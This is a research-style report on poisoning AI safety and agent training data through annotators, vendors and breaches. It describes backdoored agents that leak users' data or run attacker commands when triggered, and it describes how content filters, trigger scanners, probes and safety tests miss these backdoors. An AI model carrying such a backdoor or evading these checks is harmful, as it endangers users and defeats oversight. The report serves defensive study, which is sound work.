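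Public safety datasets vary in how many labels they have for each item. Ferrao and colleagues collected more than one judgment for 225 of their 1,275 prompts, or 18%. The preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues used has four labels for every comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice, which makes it impossible to check whether individual annotators are consistent. The AI companies' own accounts date from 2019 to 2022, and they don't show how many people now label each safety comparison for a commercial model.

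## Screening the data, robust training and testing the finished model

Some poisoned records will get past the checks on annotators. The company can still look for them in the dataset before training, use a training method that limits the effect of false labels, or search the finished model for a backdoor.

### What content filters catch

The simplest way to screen a dataset is to run every record through a guardrail model, a language model trained to flag harmful text. This is of limited use on safety data, because reversing a preference label adds no new text to flag, and unpoisoned records are also full of harmful requests.

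Training data for agents has the opposite problem, because the malicious step can look like routine work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how well filters detect such steps. They used two standard tests of agents: τ-Bench, where the agent handles customer requests with software tools, and WebArena, where it completes tasks on websites. The agents learned by SFT from traces, which record what an earlier agent saw and did at each step. In the main attack, someone posing as a data provider supplies traces in which the agent encounters a trigger and sends the user's private information to an outside server.

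The attack needed very few poisoned traces. In τ-Bench's retail setting, with about 4,000 clean samples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 made the agent leak data in 97% of tasks. On WebArena, with 45,000 training samples, the attack began to succeed at 225 poisoned samples and reached a 99% success rate at 454. If a person took two hours to write each retail trace, 100 of them would be five weeks' work.

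The poisoned agents did their ordinary tasks as well as clean ones, so testing them on those tasks would not have exposed them. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned retail samples, the attack worked on 47% of tasks for a model with 3 billion parameters and on nearly all tasks for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The choice of trigger mattered more than model size. On WebArena, at a poisoning rate of 5%, a natural-sounding trigger worked 98% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked 8% of the time.

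The sharp threshold in the retail setting should favor the defender, since a filter that removed a quarter of the 100 poisoned samples would have left too few for the attack to work. None of the four guardrail models came close:

| Guardrail model | Web, poisoned flagged | Web, clean flagged | Retail, poisoned flagged | Retail, clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
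| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean retail data because customer service involves addresses and card numbers.

In a second attack, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or a software tool, without touching the dataset. A stronger agent obeys them while collecting training data, and the company trains its own agent on that data. Someone who builds practice environments for a vendor might be able to do this. After training with 200 poisoned samples, the retail agent leaked data every time it met the planted instructions, up from 17% of tasks before the training. With 1,242 poisoned samples, the web agent did so 92% of the time, up from 41%.

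AprielGuard did much better here, flagging 69% of the poisoned web samples and no clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the remaining samples, fewer than 400, would still be enough for the attack to work, because 225 had some success in the first attack. But that success was slight, and they did not train an agent on the filtered data. Their retail estimate is also uncertain. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged the planted instructions in only 21% of poisoned samples, but it often flagged a different part of the conversation. A company that discarded every flagged conversation would probably remove more of the poisoned samples, along with half of its clean data.

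Boisvert and colleagues also examined agents that already had a backdoor, and found that the backdoor survived further training on clean data. They tried a detector called Watch the Weights, which subtracts the model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and extracts the main directions of change. It flags any task that activates those directions to an unusual degree. The detector caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of ordinary tasks in τ-Bench's airline setting and 100% of ordinary web tasks. Its baseline for normal activation came from somewhat different data, so it flagged ordinary tasks as unusual. A company with examples of its own normal traffic could calibrate it better.

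Monitoring the agent at work gave mixed results. Two guardrail models that checked its inputs and actions helped little. When judging the web agent's actions, GPT-5 mini caught every leak with no false alarms, while the larger GPT-5 caught 29%. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini caught no leaks and flagged 89% of harmless actions. Sending data to a server is often legitimate, so a judge needs information about the customer's request and the agent's earlier actions.

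### Records that stand out

A company can also look for records that are unusual compared with the rest of the dataset. Two older methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, examine how a model represents each training example internally, as a long list of numbers called activations. If poisoned examples share a trigger, their activations may be shifted in a common direction. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the records is poisoned and the shift is $\delta$. If both groups otherwise vary in the same way, described by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the covariance of the whole dataset is

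$$\Sigma_{\text{total}}=\Sigma+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\delta\delta^{\top}$$

The spectral method finds the direction in which the data varies most and removes the records farthest out along it. The poison determines that direction only if $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is larger than the greatest ordinary variance, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of records poisoned and $\delta$ is the shift between the average clean record and the average poisoned one. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the shift must be about 4.6 times the ordinary standard deviation, and at 0.5% about 14 times. Safety data varies widely because it covers everything from insults to weapons, so the method could easily miss a single annotator's trigger.

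For preference labels, a cruder search may work better. Suppose the company trains a reward model on half of its annotators' work and uses it to check the other half, where an attacker has added one phrase to 212 prompts and reversed their labels. If the reward model agrees with honest labels 73% of the time, it should disagree with about 155 of the 212 reversed labels, compared with about 57 if they were honest. That gap is 15 standard deviations, too large to be chance even in a search through millions of phrases. A person would still have to check the flagged phrases, because a reward model can also be wrong about a whole subject. The search relies on the attacker repeating one phrase, and *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues) found that backdoors with less uniform triggers are also harder to remove.

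### Tracing a behavior back to its records

Influence methods work in the other direction, starting from something the model does and estimating which training records caused it. The standard formula is

$$I(z)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

Here $z$ is a training record, $\ell$ is its loss, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $f$ measures a behavior, such as the probability that the model complies with a certain request. $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. The result estimates how much $f$ would rise if record $z$ counted slightly more in training. $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with billions of parameters the company has to approximate it.

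Influence methods are hard to use against backdoors because testers have to see the bad behavior before they can choose an $f$ that measures it, and a backdoor stays hidden until the trigger appears. Once testers know the trigger, they can find the poisoned records with an ordinary text search. Influence methods are more promising for skew, which is visible but has no phrase to search for. A company that noticed its model praising Shell could add up the influence of each annotator's records. The combined influence of several hundred comparisons from the same account might be detectable even though the influence of each one would be very small.

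### Training that tolerates reversed labels

If the company can't find the false labels, it can try to limit the damage they do. Yang, Xu and Lai, who had shown that in a simplified form of DPO a reversed label always shifts the gradient by the same amount, turned that result into a defense in October 2026. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, they give each comparison a score,

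$$s_i=\beta\,\lVert\psi(x_i,y_i^+)-\psi(x_i,y_i^-)\rVert$$

which is the size of the shift that reversing its label would cause. As before, $\psi$ is the fixed list of numbers that describes an answer. Swapping the two answers doesn't change the score, so an attacker can't disguise a comparison by reversing its label.

The company chooses $K$, the largest number of reversed labels it wants to guard against. The basic method, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores, without trying to work out which labels are false. A softer version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight. The company can combine either version with a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

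The guarantee covers every possible choice of up to $K$ reversed labels. If $F$ is the loss on the full clean dataset and $\tilde F$ is the loss the company actually trains on after trimming, then

$$\lVert\nabla\tilde F-\nabla F\rVert\;\le\;\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score, and $\delta$ is the highest score left after trimming. The first term is the harm done by deleting records, most of which may be honestly labeled. The second is the most harm the remaining false labels can do.

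This guarantee offers less protection than it seems to. By the same reasoning, $K$ reversed labels can shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}/N$, which is already part of the first term, so the limit is higher with the defense than without it. The researchers also give a sharper version that replaces the first term with the true effect of the deletions. That effect may be much smaller, but the company would need the clean labels to calculate it. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee does not rank methods.

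A further theorem shows that the trained model's distance from a clean one is at most the gradient limit divided by the curvature of the loss. The curvature can be tiny, which makes this bound very loose. The penalty adds curvature but also pulls even a clean model away from what it should have learned. All of this assumes that $K$ is at least the true number of false labels, that training stays within a bounded region, and that $\psi$ never changes.

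The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and reversed 30% of them. It trained only 384 weights on top of a small, frozen text model. The table gives the KL divergence between each method's choices among 100 candidate answers and those of a model trained on clean data, so lower is better.

| Training method | Random reversals | Highest-scoring comparisons reversed | Reversals chosen to reach a target |
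|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with the penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K worked best when the attacker reversed exactly the comparisons that Trim-K deletes. Against the targeted attack it was worse than no defense, because it removed only 42% of the false labels while also removing many honest ones. Adding the penalty fixed this, though most of the improvement came from the penalty alone.

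The correction for random errors is a rival method that assumes a known share $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong. If $\ell(z)$ is the loss for a comparison as labeled and $\ell(-z)$ is the loss with the label reversed, it trains on

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z)-\epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

When errors are random, the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average, and the method came closest to the clean model in that test. But a deliberate attacker concentrates errors where they help the attack most, while the formula applies the same correction everywhere. Under the targeted attack, the method ended up almost four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO. WDPO, designed for data that changes over time or between groups of people, did best against the targeted attack, but it was nearly as far from the clean model with no attack (0.096) as it was under attack.

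The tests with fewer false labels are more relevant to a dishonest annotator, because one annotator, or a handful, would rarely control as much as 20% of a dataset. On 6,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, scored on two candidate answers each, a targeted attack on 5% of labels left ordinary DPO at a distance of 0.015. Trim-K made no difference, and adding the penalty raised the distance to 0.039. The defense with the penalty became clearly worthwhile when the attack reached 20% of labels, where it cut the distance from 0.083 to 0.066.

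Choosing $K$ is also hard. In nine runs with 20% of labels reversed, the researchers picked the best $K$ for Trim-K without the penalty by using a clean model, which a real company would not have. In eight of those runs, the best $K$ was zero, meaning no trimming.

None of these tests included a trigger or trained a full language model. In a small neural network, where the effect of a reversal changes during training, Trim-K with the penalty again beat ordinary DPO at 30%, and recalculating the scores during training helped a little more.

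### Why safety tests miss a backdoor

Before releasing a model, a company typically sends it thousands of harmful requests and counts how often it complies. If the model refuses all of 10,000 requests, the company can be 95% confident that the model complies with fewer than about 0.03% of requests like those in the test. This estimate doesn't apply to requests that contain the trigger, because they are unlike those in the test. Testing another million requests without the trigger would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal anything about the trigger.

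Testers can't realistically find a fixed trigger phrase by guessing. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible two-token triggers, and most triggers are longer. A trigger can also be something ordinary, such as the year in *Sleeper Agents*. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a model with this kind of trigger can pass standard safety tests. It might then misbehave the following January.

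Testers can often set off a backdoor without finding its exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) taught models to respond to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which the models read as five tokens. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Larger models usually needed more of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers.

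### Searching for the trigger

In 2024, Rando and others held a competition to find the triggers in Llama-2 models that they had poisoned through preference data. The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, but a company testing its own model knows neither.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for that harder case. It relies on models' tendency to memorize training data, especially poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it continue from there under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples. The scanner then collects recurring pieces of text and tests each as a possible trigger.

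The scanner tests each candidate trigger for three signs. When a trigger is present, the other tokens in the prompt draw little information from the trigger's tokens through the model's attention mechanism. The model's output also becomes more predictable, and it differs from what the model would otherwise have written. The scanner ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of these three measures, then adds the ten best to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behavior changes.

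The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the missed cases, the trigger either never appeared among the recurring pieces of text or ranked too low. Another scanner, BAIT, found between 43% and 92% of the fixed-sentence backdoors, depending on the model family, but failed to finish within 24 hours on one family.

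The scanner needs no information about the trigger, but its last step needs a way to recognize bad behavior. For the coding models, the researchers used a program that detects security flaws. A company worried about jailbreaks can easily check whether a candidate phrase makes the model comply with harmful requests.

The scanner's reliance on memorization is a bigger concern. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the backdoor came from SFT, which trains a model to reproduce the poisoned text. PPO doesn't train the language model to imitate the annotators' records, so the model may have much less to leak. Even SFT doesn't guarantee a leak, as another team found only weak signs of memorization when it ran the scanner on its own backdoored model. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply. A universal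 jailbreak gives a different reply to every request, so the scanner may work less well on it. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defense.

### Watching the model's activations

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* separates finding a trigger from noticing the moment when a model starts to misbehave. For the second task, researchers use probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A basic probe takes two sets of contrasting prompts and subtracts their average activations:

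$$w=\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-},\qquad \text{score}(x)=w^{\top}h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's activations on prompt $x$. A high score means that the model's state resembles the first set. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and others used probes in 2024 to detect triggered behavior in the models from *Sleeper Agents*, although the prompts used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. A triggered prompt scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

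The probe has nothing to detect until someone types the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to testing it before release. When triggers are rare, even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If one prompt in a million carries the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the company gets about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

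In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, adding a jailbreak backdoor's trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. The model therefore seems to process the request as harmless, and a probe that checks the activations for signs of harm could also score it as safe.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied how a trigger works in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when triggered. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behavior. Disabling certain other features suppressed it. The method needs triggered prompts for comparison, so it is more useful for explaining a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

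### Audits that start without a suspect

An auditor may not know whether a model has a backdoor, a hidden goal or nothing wrong with it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe such audits as feasible but labor-intensive, and offer a way to narrow the search. They take a clean public model and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

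$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

$\mathcal X$ is the set of ordinary prompts and $l$ runs over the model's layers. The ordinary prompts never set off the hidden behavior, so the copy doesn't learn it. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks at where they differ most.

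One test model had a backdoor triggered by expressions of obsessive love for Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, although it didn't contain the trigger. Prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional series also stood out. An auditor could use these results to work toward the trigger. In all eight backdoored models tested, prompts with the real trigger scored far above ordinary ones.

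The method also flagged a model that hid its ability on multiple-choice questions and one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. But the audit was only partly blind. The language model that wrote the test prompts was given no information about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it to include a few subjects close to the triggers. The result for the cheating model also depended on a single group of prompts about grading.

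Two of the eight models came from the 2024 competition, and they are the closest to what a dishonest labeler could produce. Their triggers are arbitrary strings, so no subject is close to them. Harmful requests in general stood out instead, a sign that something unusual had happened to the models' refusals. But two honestly trained models also differ in how they refuse, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal test to distinguish such differences from tampering. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

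### What each defense requires

*SilentCall* sorts several known defenses by the access they need, such as the model's weights, its training data or a set of clean examples. Those requirements are a serious obstacle for someone who downloads a model from the internet. An AI company checking its own contractors' work has the weights and the data, so what it would have to know beforehand matters more.

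| Defense | Materials | Knowledge needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail filter | Training records | What a harmful record looks like |
| Outlier detection | Training records and a model's activations | Roughly how many records to remove |
| Phrase search | Preference labels and a reward model trained on other annotators' work | That the attacker reused a phrase |
| Influence methods | Training records and weights | An example of the bad behavior |
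| Correction for random errors | Preference labels | The error rate, and that errors are random |
| Trim-K | Preference labels | The largest possible number of false labels |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | How to recognize the bad behavior |
| Probes | Activations while the model is in use | Prompts that contrast good and bad behavior |
| Activation matching | Weights and a similar clean model | Subjects that might be near the trigger |

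A universal jailbreak is the easier case for these methods, because the company already knows what the model would do wrong and only needs to find the trigger. If an annotator has taught a coding agent to leak data under some rare condition, the company may know neither the condition nor the behavior.

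## Whether outside vendors widen the attack surface

The searches and filters described so far begin once the AI company has the data. By then, a vendor has recruited the annotators, checked their identities, given them instructions and software, stored their work and delivered it. Someone could corrupt the data at any of these steps, and some of these attacks don't need a dishonest annotator.

Outsourcing clearly adds people and computer systems that the AI company doesn't control. It is harder to say whether this makes a successful attack more likely, because a company that stopped using vendors would have to recruit, check and supervise a similar number of people itself.

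### Recruitment

Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, has had trouble keeping out people who did no real work. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an *Inc.* magazine investigation into a Scale project that trained Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024. Experts were supposed to do the work, but according to internal documents that *Inc.* obtained, contractors flooded the project with "spam", including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot.

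A former manager who reviewed the contractors' work told *Inc.* that Scale did no background checks and did not verify the degrees its clients required. The manager also recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to one team. Some of the people Scale caught came back. Scale disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before any work reached customers.

The episode suggests that getting hired was easy, but it shows little about whether poisoned data would have reached Google. Scale's safeguards were meant to catch worthless work, and a careful batch with a few reversed preference labels wouldn't look worthless. The spam may also have left less time for closer checks, since the former manager said there were too few people to track down the spammers.

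### Who is using the account

Identity checks at sign-up show whose documents someone used to open an account, but not who will use it later. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market that exploits this weakness. Its reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members that advertised accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. They posed as Bartolome, a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for Bartolome's personal details to open an Outlier account in that name. He claimed to get ten false accounts ready for work a day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of Bartolome's identity document, so they didn't find out whether its checks would have caught the fraud.

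They also tried to buy an account. The seller took $70 and then another $30, demanded $50 more, and never handed over the account. Some sellers are evidently scamming buyers, so the number of advertisements is a poor guide to the number of working accounts.

In a second experiment, the reporters posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings to someone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya responded. One showed a Canadian account he had used the week before and said its owner gave him half the pay. Another showed evidence of work on an Italian account. A third said he managed a team, but that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud.

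The main motive for trading accounts is pay, because the platforms set wages by country and an account registered in a rich country earns more. None of the traders the reporters dealt with proposed corrupting data. One Kenyan worker said that good work kept an account open, so people in this trade often have a reason to label carefully.

A saboteur who rented an account would get someone else's identity and possibly a good work history. A vendor that gives more weight to annotators with a record of accuracy would then trust the saboteur because of another person's work. Someone with 40 of a project's 800 accounts would also hold 5% of the places in any majority vote, without persuading anyone to collude.

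Business Insider's *AI training is booming* shows that the trade in accounts is widespread. It found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real or fake accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after its reporters flagged the problem. AI training companies forbid reselling accounts, but Scale's internal documents show that it had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

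Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it watches for suspicious behavior while people work. A student who works for Outlier said the platform had begun banning significantly more people. The 40 blocked accounts are some evidence that these controls work, though they also suggest that one person could assemble 40 accounts before the platform acted.

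Banning contributors from certain countries, a common response to fraud, may add to the demand for false accounts. Scale's memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan and Venezuela. Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, had employed many Kenyans before it left Kenya in March 2024. An experienced worker who is shut out can return only under someone else's name. The more often honest workers do this, the harder it is for a vendor to treat a false name as a sign of sabotage.

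The trade also adds people to the chain of subcontractors, a process AlgorithmWatch calls "chain lengthening". The AI company hires a vendor, the vendor hires an account holder, and the account holder passes the tasks to someone neither company has heard of. Families sometimes share one account. A vendor that scores each account as one annotator may therefore be averaging the work of several people, which would make a change in one person's behavior harder to see.

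### What North Korean workers have shown

North Korea runs the most organized false employment scheme. According to Fortune, thousands of North Korean men trained in information technology have used stolen identities and false résumés to get remote jobs in the United States and other rich countries. The FBI estimates that the scheme earned North Korea's government hundreds of millions of dollars to $1 billion over five years.

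The workers have help in the countries where they find jobs. NBC News reports that Christina Chapman, an Arizona resident, was sentenced to more than eight years in prison for assisting them. The operation used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get into more than 300 US organizations and brought in over $17 million.

Many of the workers are also very good at their jobs. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) reports that when Google's threat intelligence team told an employer that a staff member was probably North Korean, the employer replied, "You guys better be right, because that is my best guy." Some workers later steal sensitive data or extort companies that try to fire them. Accuracy tests would do little to expose such workers, because they would pass.

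Security Alliance's *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters* describes an eight-step routine in which workers linked to North Korea recruit collaborators and take control of their freelance accounts. This closely resembles the trade in Outlier annotation accounts. KELA's *Espionage Exposed* follows a network member who received offers for freelance work in structural engineering, mostly from American clients, so the scheme has spread beyond software.

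None of these cases is known to have involved data labeling. They show that a government can place many skilled people in jobs under false names and keep them there, but not that North Korea wants to poison AI models. A worker who mainly wants to earn money would also have a reason not to risk the job.

### Instructions that outsiders could edit

Annotators follow written guidelines, so someone who could change the guidelines might not need to become an annotator to poison the training data. In 2025, Business Insider reporters found that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarizes what they found in 85 documents and thousands of pages, including at least seven confidential manuals for improving Google's chatbot Bard and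 a set of 700 prompts for an xAI project.

The ability to edit matters more for poisoning than the leaked secrets that news coverage focused on. Suppose someone edits the guidelines to favor the less safe answer for one type of fraud. If 2% of a dataset of 42,500 comparisons involves that fraud, the change affects 850 comparisons. If 70% of annotators follow the new rule, about 595 labels will be wrong, or 1.4% of the dataset, even though every annotator is honest.

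Majority voting would make this slightly worse. When each annotator has a 70% chance of following the bad rule, a panel of three reaches the wrong verdict 78% of the time, because voting reduces errors only when most annotators are right. Gold questions would help if their answers came from someone who hadn't read the altered guidelines. A change to the guidelines is also much easier to notice than a few bad labels, since hundreds of people read the guidelines and Google Docs keeps earlier versions. The method therefore suits skew better than a backdoor, because a rule that mentioned a strange phrase would prompt questions.

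Scale had also left lists of its contractors publicly accessible, with email addresses next to ratings such as "high quality" or "cheating". Outsiders could edit some of these lists. If managers relied on them, an attacker might have been able to keep a dishonest annotator on a project, or get an honest one removed, by changing a rating. There is no public evidence that anyone altered a guideline or a rating. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly.

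### What the Mercor breach means for the data

The vendor Mercor was breached in 2026 through software it used. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) explains that a hacking group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys, including those for databases and cloud storage, from the computers that ran it. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, Nolan (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have Mercor's data.

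According to court filings and their own claims, the hackers took about four terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. They may also have obtained the methods that Mercor's customers use to select and label data. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that some customers' datasets were also compromised.

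Public accounts describe the intruders copying data, but none describes them altering training data. Whether they could have altered it depends on whether the stolen credentials allowed changes or only reading, which Mercor has not disclosed. According to Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, the company brought in outside forensic experts. They could check for changes by comparing the stored records with older backups, provided the intruders had not reached the backups too.

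An intruder who stole a copy of the dataset and could also change the original records might use the copy to choose which labels to reverse when poisoning the data. Pathmanathan and colleagues also chose which labels to reverse in their strongest attacks.

The theft could also help later attackers even if nobody changed a record in 2026. Recorded interviews and identity documents could help someone pass as a real contractor, and details of a labeling process could reveal how a company checks the work. Nobody has reported an attempt at either.

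The breach affected several AI companies because Mercor's clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. In early April, OpenAI said it was investigating but had not paused its projects. The Next Web treats the shared supplier mainly as a threat to trade secrets. Mercor makes separate datasets for each client, so changing one wouldn't change the others, which limits the risk to data integrity. But the same intruder could edit several datasets, and an annotator who moved between projects could plant the same trigger in different companies' data.

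### Microsoft's work on poisoned demonstrations

A vendor that sells complete sets of example solutions has more influence than any of its annotators. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November post on Microsoft's security blog, warned that poisoned datasets and models could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of its authors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed experiment published the same month. The experiment planted backdoors in two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

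The researchers started with about 2,400 coding tasks that a larger model had solved correctly using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then made poisoned copies of some solutions, in which the agent came across the trigger in something it read, such as a file, and responded with a harmful command. For every poisoned copy, they added a matching one without the trigger, in which the agent carried on normally. This taught the model to react to the trigger rather than to the surrounding context.

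The researchers tested three harmful commands. One deleted the user's files, another sent every later command to the attacker, and the third gave the attacker remote access to the machine. The table gives the attack success rate in five software projects that were not in the training data. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of ordinary ones.

| Harmful command | 4B, 25% poisoning | 4B, 50% poisoning | 9B, 25% poisoning | 9B, 50% poisoning |
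|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Leak commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Give remote access | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

On tasks like those in training, the attacks succeeded at least 86% of the time even at the lower poisoning rate. The extra poison mainly helped the backdoor work in unfamiliar projects. The models almost never issued the harmful command without the trigger.

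The backdoor also carried over to other coding tools, though less reliably. The smaller model leaked commands in 97% of tests when it ran in Claude Code, 74% in a tool called Pi and 37% in OpenAI's Codex. Codex uses a different format for commands, which probably explains much of the drop. A vendor's poisoned demonstrations could affect products other than the one used to record them.

Supervised fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have warned a buyer. Syros and colleagues repaired some of this damage with brief reinforcement learning. The smaller model's score on a test of command-line tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after fine-tuning, then rose to 35.6% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor's success rate barely changed, from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model recovered less, but its backdoor also remained. An AI company that bought poisoned demonstrations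 and then ran its own reinforcement learning might therefore improve the agent without removing the backdoor.

The attacker in the study controls the training method as well as the data and publishes the finished model for others to download, whereas a vendor would control only the data. The attack also uses far more poisoned records than one annotator could reasonably produce. With 2,400 ordinary records, a 50% rate means about 1,200 poisoned ones. At two hours each, these would take one person 2,400 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. A dishonest vendor could produce that many, and an intruder might be able to insert them into a vendor's files.

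The poisoned records would be easy to find if anyone read them. The attack worked in unfamiliar projects only when these records included reasoning in which the agent openly acknowledged the trigger and the harmful command. Without that reasoning, the success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. About a quarter of the training set was poisoned, counting the matching clean records, so a reviewer who read ten records at random would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. The attack that Boisvert and colleagues ran against retail agents would be much harder to catch this way. It used 100 poisoned samples among some 4,000 clean ones, so ten random records would include a poisoned one only 22% of the time.

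### Would employees be safer?

A vendor has some advantages over an AI company that hires its own annotators. It can compare a worker's behavior across many projects, and it can assign tasks at random from a large pool so that nobody chooses which comparisons to label. It can also rotate people before any of them labels much of a dataset. In a dataset of 42,500 comparisons, a limit of 200 per person would keep a lone attacker's share below 0.5%. Anthropic's early project, where a few workers produced most of the data, had no such limit.

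Using several vendors also limits how much of the data any one of them can corrupt, but it gives attackers more places to try. If each of $n$ vendors has a chance $p$ of being compromised, and the compromises are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For illustration, the table uses a $p$ of 5% and equal shares for all vendors. The second-to-last column shows how much of its work a compromised vendor would have to poison to reach 5% of all preference comparisons, and the last column shows how much it would have to poison to supply 90 poisoned records in a set of 4,500 refusal examples.

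| Vendors | Chance that at least one is compromised | Share of its comparisons to poison | Share of its refusal examples to poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 20% |

If a company splits the work evenly among ten vendors, an attack that needs 5% of the comparisons would have to corrupt half of one vendor's work, which ordinary quality checks should catch. Splitting the work protects less against an attack that needs a fixed number of records. If 90 poisoned examples were enough in a set of 45,000 refusal examples, a compromised vendor would have to corrupt only 2% of its 4,500. Using more vendors also raises the chance that at least one of them is compromised.

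The assumption that vendors are independent is also optimistic, because two vendors may use the same software and, without knowing it, the same people. The malicious LiteLLM code reached thousands of companies, and people who trade annotator accounts offer access to several platforms, including Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific.

Moving the work in-house would remove some of these weaknesses, but employees can do more damage than annotators. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. The company said its commercial models were unaffected and reports of enormous losses were exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The intern had access to the training process, so checks on annotators' labels would not have prevented the interference.

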